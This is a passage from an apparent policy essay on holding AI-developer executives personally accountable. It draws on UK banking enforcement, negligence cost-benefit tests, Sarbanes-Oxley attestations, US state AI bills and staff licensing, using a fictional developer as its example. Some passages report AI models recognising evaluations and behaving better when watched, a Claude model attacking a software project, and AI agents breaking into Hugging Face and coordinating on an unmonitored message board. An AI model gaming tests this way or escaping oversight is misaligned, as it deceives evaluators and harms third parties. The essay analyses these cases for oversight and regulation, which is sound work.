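- proof that SABIS had finished its preparations, in place of a prediction that it would;
- evidence that SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances and not just collected them;
- an updated letter before the board decided on 18 April, since SABIS had finished the remaining tests the day before.

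He had to notice that a supplier was telling him what it hoped would happen, and ask what it knew. This did not require him to guess which part of the system would break.

The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the year, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB a total of £48.5 million, according to Linklaters. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal has tested the PRA's reasoning.

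Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA faulted Abarca for the assurance he personally gave the board. It leaves open whether senior managers might one day be liable for their subordinates' failings. A later case against Hunter, a former bank chief executive, also depended on whether he had taken reasonable steps. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* calls the case unusual because he had at various times also done some of the work of the chief risk officer and the finance director.

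Abarca's case is the closest precedent for an AI developer. He had to decide whether a complicated system was ready, relying on tests run by the people who had built it. He also had a deadline, which TSB had announced almost a month before it finished the new plan. The decision was very hard to undo, as releasing a model's weights would be.

The PRA also wrote that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. A range leaves room for competent people to disagree, but only within limits. The PRA could identify those limits because everyone knew that a working bank lets customers log in and pay their bills. The evidence Abarca needed either existed already or would exist within days. Brandt, by contrast, could ask every question on the list above and get two incompatible answers from equally qualified people.

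### Where AI strains the standard

So few people have been head of safety that a regulator cannot easily judge what a competent one would have done. Tarn's rivals might test for biological weapons in five different ways, and one or two might not test at all. If every developer skips a precaution, an executive can say that she did what everybody does. An OpenAI spokesman said something similar about the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in.

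US courts have long been wary of the argument that a precaution is unnecessary because few others in the industry take it. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. Radios were cheap, though, and plainly worked. The case would have been harder for him if half the experts had thought that radios made tugs more dangerous.

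Some AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decades above one in ten, while others put it thousands of times lower. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have records of many fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Whether an executive wants to release a model or delay it, they can usually find a respected scientist whose view of the danger supports that choice.

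Tests help narrow the disagreement, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, records more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026). In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

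Suppose a dangerous model fails Brandt's test nine times in ten when it does not recognise the test, and always behaves well when it does. If it never recognises the test, it has a 10% chance of passing. If it recognises the test half the time, that chance rises to 55%, so the same pass gives Brandt much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Developers have reported this problem themselves, so by December 2026 an executive ought to know about it. Brandt would not have to solve it, but she should ask how often the model appeared to recognise the test and should not tell the board that the model is safe because it passed. Abarca got into trouble for passing on an assurance without its caveats.

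### Putting a price on a delay

Economists have a simple test of negligence, which Hand set out in 1947 in a case about another barge. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. (The FRONTIER bill also contains a cost-benefit benchmark.)

Suppose Tarn could delay its model by 60 days to finish the tests. The delay would cost $500 million and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, halving it reduces the expected loss by $500,000 ($100 billion divided by 200,000). Other starting estimates give very different answers.

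| Chance of disaster without the delay | Expected harm the delay prevents | Is a $500 million delay due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | No, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | It exactly breaks even |
| 1 in 20 | $2.5 billion | Yes |

Serious experts could hold any of these estimates. A judge who applied the test would be choosing between experts, and that choice would decide the case. The formula is less objective than it looks because nearly all of the disagreement is about one number in it.

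After a disaster, a judge will tend to favor the higher risk estimates, partly from bias and partly because the disaster is evidence for them. Suppose estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 looked equally plausible beforehand. The disaster was 1,000 times more likely under the first, so it is strong evidence that the first was right. But the executives did not have that evidence when they made the decision. A safe release is almost no evidence either way, because 99 in 100 releases would be safe even if the higher estimate were right. Tarn could therefore release a dozen models safely and still have been careless each time.

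The test is more useful if the judge does not try to find the true probability. Suppose Tarn's chief executive thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimist's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, and a 10% chance that the pessimist's estimate of 1 in 100 is. His combined estimate is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the expert he thinks is probably wrong. He may still decide not to delay, since the delay is worth only about $50 million to him, but he cannot reasonably ignore the pessimist and treat the risk as 1 in 100,000.

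If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, he would also have a duty to take some cheaper precautions. A $5 million outside review that cut that chance by a tenth would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so he should pay for it. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000, while the delay is worth its cost only if the chance is at least 1 in 100. A judge can therefore often find that an executive neglected the cheap precautions without deciding which expert was right about the expensive one.

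Tarn would supply the $500 million figure itself, so the judge should check that as well. Some of the lost sales would go to rivals, which hurts Tarn but costs society as a whole much less.

### What could a judge rely on instead?

A judge who can't determine the probability of harm could look at how the executive made the decision. The UK standard already tends toward this approach, which suits a field where good decisions can have bad outcomes. Brandt would fare well under it if she had sought out the strongest opposing view, passed it on to the board and said in advance which results would make her object to the release.

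However, executives can fake a process, or at least pad one. Before its migration, TSB had more than 40 reports from consultants, a 972-page memorandum recommending that the board go ahead, and a grid of assurance questions with the evidence filed in a virtual data room. Every executive attested that their department was ready, and the attestations were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph. Lawyers would probably advise an AI developer to produce even more paperwork. A regulator should care less about the amount of paperwork than about whether any of it ever changed a decision. Abarca had some evidence of this in his favour, since he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017.

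The company's own safety framework is a firmer standard. People who knew the technology wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, which deals with much of the hindsight problem. A manager who breaks the company's own rule to meet a deadline should need a very good explanation. When TSB postponed the migration, it adopted something similar, a set of 15 guiding principles to reduce risk, mostly about testing. In January 2018 its risk department warned that keeping to an April date would mean departing from three of them.

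But a company that writes its own safety framework can also weaken it. If Tarn's framework requires a delay whenever a model gives useful help with a weapon, Tarn could change "useful" to "decisive" a month before the release, and Brandt would then be in compliance. To prevent this, a regulator could judge executives by the version in force when training began, unless the company had published its reasons for a change and somebody outside management had approved it. Companies would still have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a strict one gives the regulator more promises to enforce. Only a minimum standard set from outside the company would remove that incentive.

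Several safety-critical industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil, use a written safety argument, often called a safety case. The company must explain why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use and give the evidence and assumptions behind each step. Tarn might argue that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon because the model failed at the relevant tasks and its filters blocked the questions it could have answered. Tarn would then have to state its assumption that the model did not hold back because it recognised the tests. Critics could challenge that assumption, whereas Abarca's single paragraph gave the board nothing specific to challenge.

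The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and thought that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had decades of experience with aircraft to draw on, whereas an AI safety case may rest on an assumption that nobody yet knows how to check.

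Outside review helps with the bias, because a reviewer who has no shares in Tarn and no part in the launch is more likely to notice what is missing. The PRA includes expert advice, internal or external, among the steps that might be reasonable, and the FCA can hold it against a manager if they failed to get an independent opinion where one was appropriate.

When experts disagree this much, though, a company can choose a reviewer who is likely to give the answer it wants. It could also commission three reviews and show the board only the most favorable one. TSB hired consultants and its migration still failed, so hiring outsiders is not enough. An AI regulator could require executives to disclose every review they commissioned, including any they cancelled, and to give directors the full reports instead of summaries.

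Executives would most like a safe harbour, a list of steps that protects anyone who follows it. The two UK regulators differ on this. The FCA will not act against a person for behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance at the time, or with certain other material it has published. A bank executive who had followed the good practice in the FCA's October 2026 examples on AI might try to rely on that promise. The PRA, however, says its guidance on the duty of responsibility creates neither minimum standards nor safe harbours.

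A safe harbour would give Brandt certainty and might make good people more willing to take her job. It would also fix the standard at what the regulator understood when it wrote the list. A list from early 2026 might well have required a sandbox for hacking tests but not monitoring of whether the agents stayed in it. Companies would have little reason to do more than the list required, and an executive who saw a new danger and kept quiet could be fully protected, despite being the one most in need of a penalty.

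The regulator could protect warnings instead of releases. If Brandt told the board and the regulator about a serious doubt before the decision, nobody could later use that report as evidence against her, unless she had lied in it. She would still answer for the rest of her work. This protection would ease the fear that the SEC's case against Timothy Brown created among security chiefs, and the regulator could offer it without first knowing which models are safe.

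## Should executives have to certify compliance in writing?

A regulator that judges executives by whether they took reasonable steps has to work out afterwards what they knew and did. An officer attestation records some of that in advance, because an executive has to vouch in writing for the company's compliance, often once a year. American statutes usually call this a certification, but it is unrelated to the UK's yearly certification of staff. Executives of US public companies have signed such statements about their companies' accounts since 2002. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required them from AI developers too, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the laws that California and New York have passed since then do not require them.

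### What a signature adds

Suppose Tarn, the fictional AI developer, had to file a yearly statement, signed by its chief executive, that it monitored every test in which a model could run code. Without this requirement, a regulator who wanted to hold the chief executive accountable for an unmonitored test would have to show that a competent executive would have decided differently. With it, the regulator could instead show that the chief executive signed a false statement, either knowing it was false or without checking. Experts may disagree about how dangerous the unmonitored test was, but they would not disagree about whether it was monitored.

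Authorities tend to find false statements easier to punish than poor judgement. Jes Staley's career in finance ended over a letter that misled the FCA about a friendship, and a jury convicted Joe Sullivan of concealing a data breach at Uber, not of failing to prevent it. The PRA did fault Carlos Abarca for poor judgement, but its case against him also concerned an assurance he gave TSB's board.

Requiring executives to sign also leads them to question their staff. Before he signs, Tarn's chief executive will probably ask Helen Brandt, the head of safety, to sign a similar statement to him, and she will ask the same of the people who run the tests. US companies call these sub-certifications. An engineer who is asked to sign may know that the monitors were off for one test, and he must then either report it or sign a false statement.

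If an OpenAI executive had been required to give a regulator a statement about monitoring on 30 June 2026, roughly a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody would have had a reason to ask about the unmonitored hacking tests. The answer might still have been wrong, since the company's leaders were not hearing about the agents' message board either.

Signed assurances from further down the chain can protect an executive as well as inform him, because a file of them, like the one TSB collected before its migration, makes his reliance on them look reasonable. A regulator therefore needs to know what the executive did to check the assurances, as well as how many people below him signed.

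### The evidence from company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must sign a statement with each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated those controls. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud involving management.

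Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and makes it a crime to sign it knowing that the report does not comply. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million for a wilful offence.

Much of what executives certify under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act concerns their own actions. A finance chief may not know about a fraud in a distant subsidiary, but he knows whether he evaluated the company's internal controls.

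Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. One of them, Weston Smith, said he had at first refused to sign the company's certificate in August 2002, so having to sign made at least one person hesitate. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a civil suit by shareholders, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

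A signature establishes what an executive vouched for, but not that the executive knew it was false. Prosecutors still had to convince a jury that Scrushy knew, and he was acquitted. An AI regulator would have an easier task if it only had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that an executive had signed without taking reasonable steps to check.

Researchers have struggled to measure what the certificates achieved. In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors treated certification as a non-event. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that investors reacted well to companies that certified. But share prices reflect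 what investors believed, and executives could have become more careful without investors noticing.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies flattered their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to reach a target. AI developers might adapt in a similar way. If Brandt has to certify that Tarn ran every test in its safety framework, Tarn has a reason to put fewer tests in the framework.

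The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) introduced it alongside a new regulator for auditors, stricter rules on auditors' independence and longer prison sentences for fraud. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed the research in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that nobody could confidently say how much of the improvement was due to the Act.

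The psychological evidence for written certification is weaker than it once seemed. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, claimed that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top. They later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. The case for officer attestations rests on the questions and legal exposure they create, not on the idea that signing makes people honest.

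### Certificates about cybersecurity and privacy

Security and privacy are closer to AI safety than accounting is, because nobody can check whether a system is secure by adding up figures. New York's Department of Financial Services has required yearly cybersecurity certificates from banks, insurers and other licensed firms since 2018, under 23 NYCRR 500. Originally the board's chair or a senior officer could sign. Since the department tightened the rule in 2023, the highest-ranking executive and the head of security must both sign, and the firm must keep the supporting evidence for five years.

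A firm that did not comply must now file an acknowledgement that lists the rules it failed to meet and gives a timetable for meeting them. Previously, it could only file a false certificate or file nothing. The change is an improvement, because someone who can certify only full compliance will be tempted to overlook a few gaps.

The department has acted on false certificates. In 2021 a broker, National Securities Corporation, paid the department a $3 million fine, partly because it had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, an extra login check after the password.

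In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed with the FTC to pay $5 billion over privacy failures and to accept a long-term order. The order requires the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that its privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC warned that a false certificate would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties.

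Two of the five commissioners opposed the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Zuckerberg off for past conduct. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, but it brought the action against the company, not Zuckerberg. A chief executive who sees this may reasonably conclude that he faces little personal risk, and may come to treat the quarterly certificate as routine paperwork from his lawyers.

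### How the signature dropped out of AI law

The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required an AI developer to submit a yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification would have had to cover the model's hazardous capabilities, the results of testing and the risk that the developer's own safety protocol might be insufficient.

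The same draft included another certificate that came closer to a promise of safety. A developer could avoid many of the bill's duties by certifying, again under penalty of perjury, why it believed a model qualified for an exemption. The exemption required "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Before June, the bill would have required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility". The new draft also specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. A developer that made an honest mistake could correct it by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it complied.

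Perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so opponents exaggerated when they warned that the perjury clause could send founders to prison for failing to foresee how other people would misuse a model. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, still removed the clause in August 2024 as part of a package of concessions.

The bill that the California Legislature passed later that month dropped the exemption and its certificate but still required a yearly statement to the state's attorney general, signed at the same level. The signing officer now had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the documents they reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and any outsiders they relied on. Filling in a form like that would almost certainly have made Abarca notice how much depended on one letter from a supplier.

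However, the first statement could come as late as 30 days after a developer released a model or put it to use, which is too late to prevent a bad release. The yearly duty applied only while the model was in commercial or public use, so it might not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The bill's largest penalties, 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training and up to 30% for later violations, applied only to violations that caused or imminently threatened harm. The bill set no specific penalty for an officer who signed a false statement.

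Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as "a very light-touch approach" and lists no duty that involves an officer's signature. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

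New York also moved away from naming people. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. A New York State Senate bill enacted in March 2026 replaced that text with provisions for "internal governance practices" and three contact persons. The first contact is responsible for receiving inquiries, which a junior lawyer could do.

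In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework already violates the law and can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An officer attestation there would therefore attach a person's name to a duty the company already has. The office that enforces the law is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has years of experience with cybersecurity certificates. The office can prescribe the form on which developers register and could probably require a senior executive to sign for its accuracy, but requiring a certificate of compliance with the framework may take new legislation.

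Illinois relies on the signature of an outside lead auditor. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI".

The federal FRONTIER bill goes further in the same direction. The US House of Representatives text does not require a developer's executives to certify anything, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no such requirement. Instead, a lead auditor would certify the results of a yearly audit of whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own framework. At the largest companies, a licensed verification organisation would also report at least every six months on whether the safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The organisation's lead partner would certify that the report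 was accurate and left out nothing material.

A verification organisation would have good reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even with a legal right to see everything, outsiders also depend on what the company shows them, and only people inside Tarn can know that an alarming result is missing from the folder the auditors opened.

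The bill's drafters seem to have assumed that companies have senior people responsible for their frameworks, since the auditor must assess how each company designates and empowers them. Requiring those people to sign a certification of compliance would take one more clause. If Congress passed the bill without that clause, states probably could not add the requirement themselves, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk.

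Even without written certification, knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is already a crime, and a company that misrepresented its response to an assessment could be fined up to $1 million a day. But when nobody has signed a report, investigators must first find out who wrote it, who approved it and which of them knew the truth.

### The White House accord

Six company leaders signed a safety document in September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. President Trump signed it too. The leaders promised to introduce "robust internal controls", hire an external auditor to assess them and have a board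 committee review the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers.

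Besides lacking a penalty, the accord differs from an officer attestation because its signatories promised to take certain steps, whereas an attestation states that the company has taken them. A change in circumstances can explain why someone broke a promise, but not why they signed a false account of the past year.

In December the companies made their promises easier to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

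The commitments are still voluntary, but a regulator could turn them into a written attestation with very little drafting. In February 2027, each of the six leaders could sign a page stating which of the five steps their company had taken and when. The signatories have already accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

### What could an honest executive sign?

Brandt could fairly easily certify that Tarn had followed its procedures. She can check the records, her staff can confirm their own parts, and a court can decide whether the statement was true without choosing between experts on catastrophic risk. But Tarn could follow a weak framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, and Brandt's certificate would be truthful. Customers and officials might even take it as a guarantee of safety.

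The public would prefer a certificate that the model is safe. One argument for demanding it is that the people who profit from a release also know the most about the model. If none of Tarn's leaders will sign one, the board and the regulator should want to know before the release.

An honest person often could not sign a statement that a model is safe, because nobody can rule out that the model recognised the tests and behaved better as a result, or that users will find an ability the testers missed. Suppose Tarn has four candidates for head of safety. Three think there is a 2% chance that the new model will cause a disaster, and the fourth sees no danger. If the job requires signing that the model is safe, the fourth candidate is the most likely to get the job.

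Lawmakers could soften the wording, as the FRONTIER bill does by defining acceptable risk in relation to a model's benefits. The certificate would then be an opinion. In a 2015 case about what the pharmacy company Omnicare had told investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. That reasoning came from securities law, but it suggests that an AI certificate could sensibly let an executive give an opinion about the risk while requiring the executive to vouch for the evidence behind it.

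| Statement | Could Brandt honestly sign it? | What would show that it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| We ran every test that our framework requires | Yes, after checking the records | A test that nobody ran |
| I have given the board every result I know of that suggests serious danger | Yes | An email in which she discussed a result she left out |
| These are all the breaches of our framework that I know of | Yes, even if the list is long | A breach that she knew about and omitted |
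| I believe the remaining risk is acceptable, for these reasons | Only if she believes it | Evidence that she did not, or that she hid important facts |
| This model will not cause a catastrophe | No | A catastrophe |

The second and third statements are the most valuable because Brandt can make them without predicting the future or settling a scientific dispute, and they concern facts that an outside auditor could easily miss. They would also help somewhat if the framework were weak, because she would have to disclose a dangerous result even from a test the framework did not require.

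Brandt and the chief executive should both sign the fourth statement. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, so he should certify that he considers the risk acceptable, and she should certify the test results he relied on. Otherwise he could use her signature to avoid responsibility for his own decision. New York's rule requiring both the top executive and the head of security to sign is a reasonable precedent, although both certify the same thing.

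Executives should certify compliance in writing before a release, and before staff start using a powerful new model inside the company. A yearly statement would soon be out of date at a developer that releases several models a year. Quarterly statements, like those that US executives sign about their companies' financial accounts, could cover monitoring, security and the tests that never lead to a product.

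The regulator would also have to treat an honest list of failures differently from an incomplete one. If it fined Brandt for every breach she reported, her next list would be shorter, probably because she had left breaches out. The regulator should hold Tarn responsible for the breaches themselves and Brandt for anything she knowingly omitted.

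## Should technical staff have to be certified as fit for their roles?

When Helen Brandt, Tarn's head of safety, signs a statement about the company's tests, she relies on engineers whom no regulator has checked. In UK finance, employers must certify each year that staff at that level are fit and proper for the job. A similar rule could sensibly cover a few dozen people at each frontier developer. But it would achieve little if the developer could set the standard, judge who meets it, and refuse to certify anyone who complained.

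### What "fit and proper" means

The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The FCA applies them to the senior managers it approves and expects firms to apply substantially the same factors to the staff they certify.

Under the FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria*, a firm assessing honesty looks at matters such as criminal convictions, past investigations, dismissals and whether the person has been candid with regulators. A conviction does not automatically rule anyone out, because the firm also considers how serious and recent it was and whether it is relevant to the job. Competence covers training, experience and whether the person has enough time to do the work. Financial soundness covers unpaid court debts and bankruptcy, but having little money does not count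 against anyone.

Under the FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, the yearly renewal of a certificate should be less detailed than the first assessment. But if someone moves to a certified role that needs different skills, the firm should assess those skills before the person starts. A firm that refuses a certificate must tell the person in writing what it proposes to do next and why.

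The FCA's *SYSC 22.2 Getting, giving and updating references* requires a former employer in the regime to disclose serious misconduct from any time, although references usually cover six years. The employer must also correct a reference if it later learns something significant. Suppose Tom Reid, who investigated suspicious payments at Calder Bank, leaves for a rival in March, and in November Calder discovers that he had closed cases without reading them. Calder must ask whether the rival still employs him and, if so, send it the new information. Calder's duty to correct the reference lasts six years after he left.

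### The people who approve trading algorithms

One certified role, in algorithmic trading, closely resembles the work of an AI developer. Many financial firms trade through algorithms, which can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. In 2012 a technician at the US broker Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. The firm sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

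In the UK, the FCA requires a certificate for anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm or of a change to one. It also requires one for people who have significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of algorithms, or who decide whether an algorithm complies with the rules, which includes testing it. The requirement applies whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it.

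The FCA also addresses who counts as having approved something. If several people sign off different aspects, they all count as approvers. If a junior and a senior person sign off the same aspect, only the senior person counts, unless the firm's procedures let that person sign without a detailed review, in which case both do. A manager therefore can't avoid the role by signing without a detailed review.

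Certified technical staff must pass the general fitness test and know their subject. *General Organisational Requirements*, a chapter of the UK's rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to have enough staff who understand its systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, its trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm specifies the skills they need. Another chapter, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update. The PRA's *Testing and deployment* says that a competent team that did not develop the code should test it.

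The rules have not made everybody competent. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA found that some compliance staff at the ten trading firms it covered had very strong technical knowledge, while others knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded. At some firms it was unclear who owned important parts of the deployment process. The review is weak evidence against certification, because the FCA was not assessing certificates and many compliance staff would not have needed this one. But it suggests that firms will set very different standards if they are left to define the necessary skills.

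### Exams and bars in the United States

FINRA, which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires people to pass the relevant exams or obtain a waiver before it can register them. FINRA (2026) restated this requirement in July.

The SEC (2016) approved extending this registration requirement to the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing trading algorithms, and to those who supervise that work day to day. If a head trader devises a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both must register, but a junior programmer on the team does not have to. If a firm buys an algorithm and leaves it unchanged, the person who monitors its performance must register.

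FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires new applicants who design trading algorithms to pass two exams, a general one on the securities industry and one for traders. Human traders take the same exams, so passing shows that a designer knows what market rules forbid, but not that the code works. FINRA and the SEC expected better-educated developers to make fewer mistakes, such as failing to check orders or leaving out risk controls, but the SEC's order cites no data on whether the exams have this effect.

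FINRA can also bar people from the industry, which stops them from simply joining another broker. According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, it barred 182 individuals and suspended 354 in 2024. FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives in 2025, or roughly 3,500 for every bar. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from more than 1,300 in 2015.

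### Would a FINRA for AI reach individuals?

Several people proposed a FINRA for AI in 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Google adopted the idea in June and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for it in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop such a plan.

These proposals mostly cover companies and models. In Thomas's own design, the members of the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would be developers with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The SRO's staff would audit them, and models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use. The only provision for individuals is that each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign off on tests "could be required to hold an SRO-issued license".

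Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Hassabis's plan with those of his rivals Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants an international forum like the nuclear one. Axios mentions no licences for individuals in any of the three plans. This is a little odd, since FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, registers brokers, and the aviation agency licenses pilots. Hassabis and Amodei have borrowed only the parts of those systems that cover companies and products.

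Thomas's licence would be useful mainly because Tarn could not take it away. If the chief executive dismissed Brandt for refusing to approve a misleading test report, she could show her licence to another developer. She could also lose it if she approved the report. A certificate issued by Tarn would not protect her after a dismissal or make her worry about approving the report.

### Which AI staff?

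An AI regulator could start with the people who can remove a safeguard with a single decision. The table lists five suggested roles and a way to test each.

| Role | A mistake the person could make | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the start or restart of a training run or agent test | Restarting after an escape without learning how it happened | Read the file on a past incident and decide whether to restart |
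| Designing tests for dangerous abilities | Trusting a pass when the model had recognised the test | Find an ability that engineers have deliberately hidden in a small model |
| Holding access to model weights | Letting a thief copy them | Handle a simulated theft, after a background check |
| Switching off monitoring | Leaving it off during a risky test | Say which of ten planned tests could safely run without it |
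| Judging alerts about AI agents | Dismissing a real attack | Pick out the real attacks from 50 recorded alerts |

The rules on trading algorithms offer one way to decide when a certificate should be necessary. The FCA treats an algorithm as deployed once it can generate orders, even if it has not yet done so. An AI regulator could similarly require approval from a certified person once a model can run code or reach other computers, whether or not any customer has it. This would have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

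Certification would not necessarily have prevented that attack. The OpenAI staff who advised in June that the test did not need to stop already knew about the agents' message board, so the problem may have been a lack of clear instructions or authority, which an exam does not provide, more than a lack of skill.

Financial soundness also matters less for most of these roles. A check makes sense for people with access to the model weights, since heavy debts could tempt them to sell the weights. A tester is more likely to hold a large amount of company shares whose value depends on the next release, and the UK test would not detect that conflict of interest because it covers debts.

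### What could an exam cover?

There is no agreed body of knowledge for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. FINRA lets research analysts skip part of their exam if they have passed certain levels of an established professional qualification for financial analysts. A body that certified AI testers would have no comparable qualification to accept.

The part of an exam that covers rules could be ready quickly. Someone who can switch off monitoring should know what the company's safety framework requires, who must approve an exception and how soon the company must report an incident. FINRA requires roughly this kind of knowledge from people who design trading algorithms.

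Practical exercises could test skill without requiring anyone to settle how dangerous AI is. For example, engineers could hide an ability in a small model and ask candidates to find it, so examiners would know the right answer. Examiners would need to replace the exercises often, because a method that finds hidden abilities in this year's models may fail on next year's. Passing would also be only weak evidence that a candidate could find abilities nobody knew to look for.

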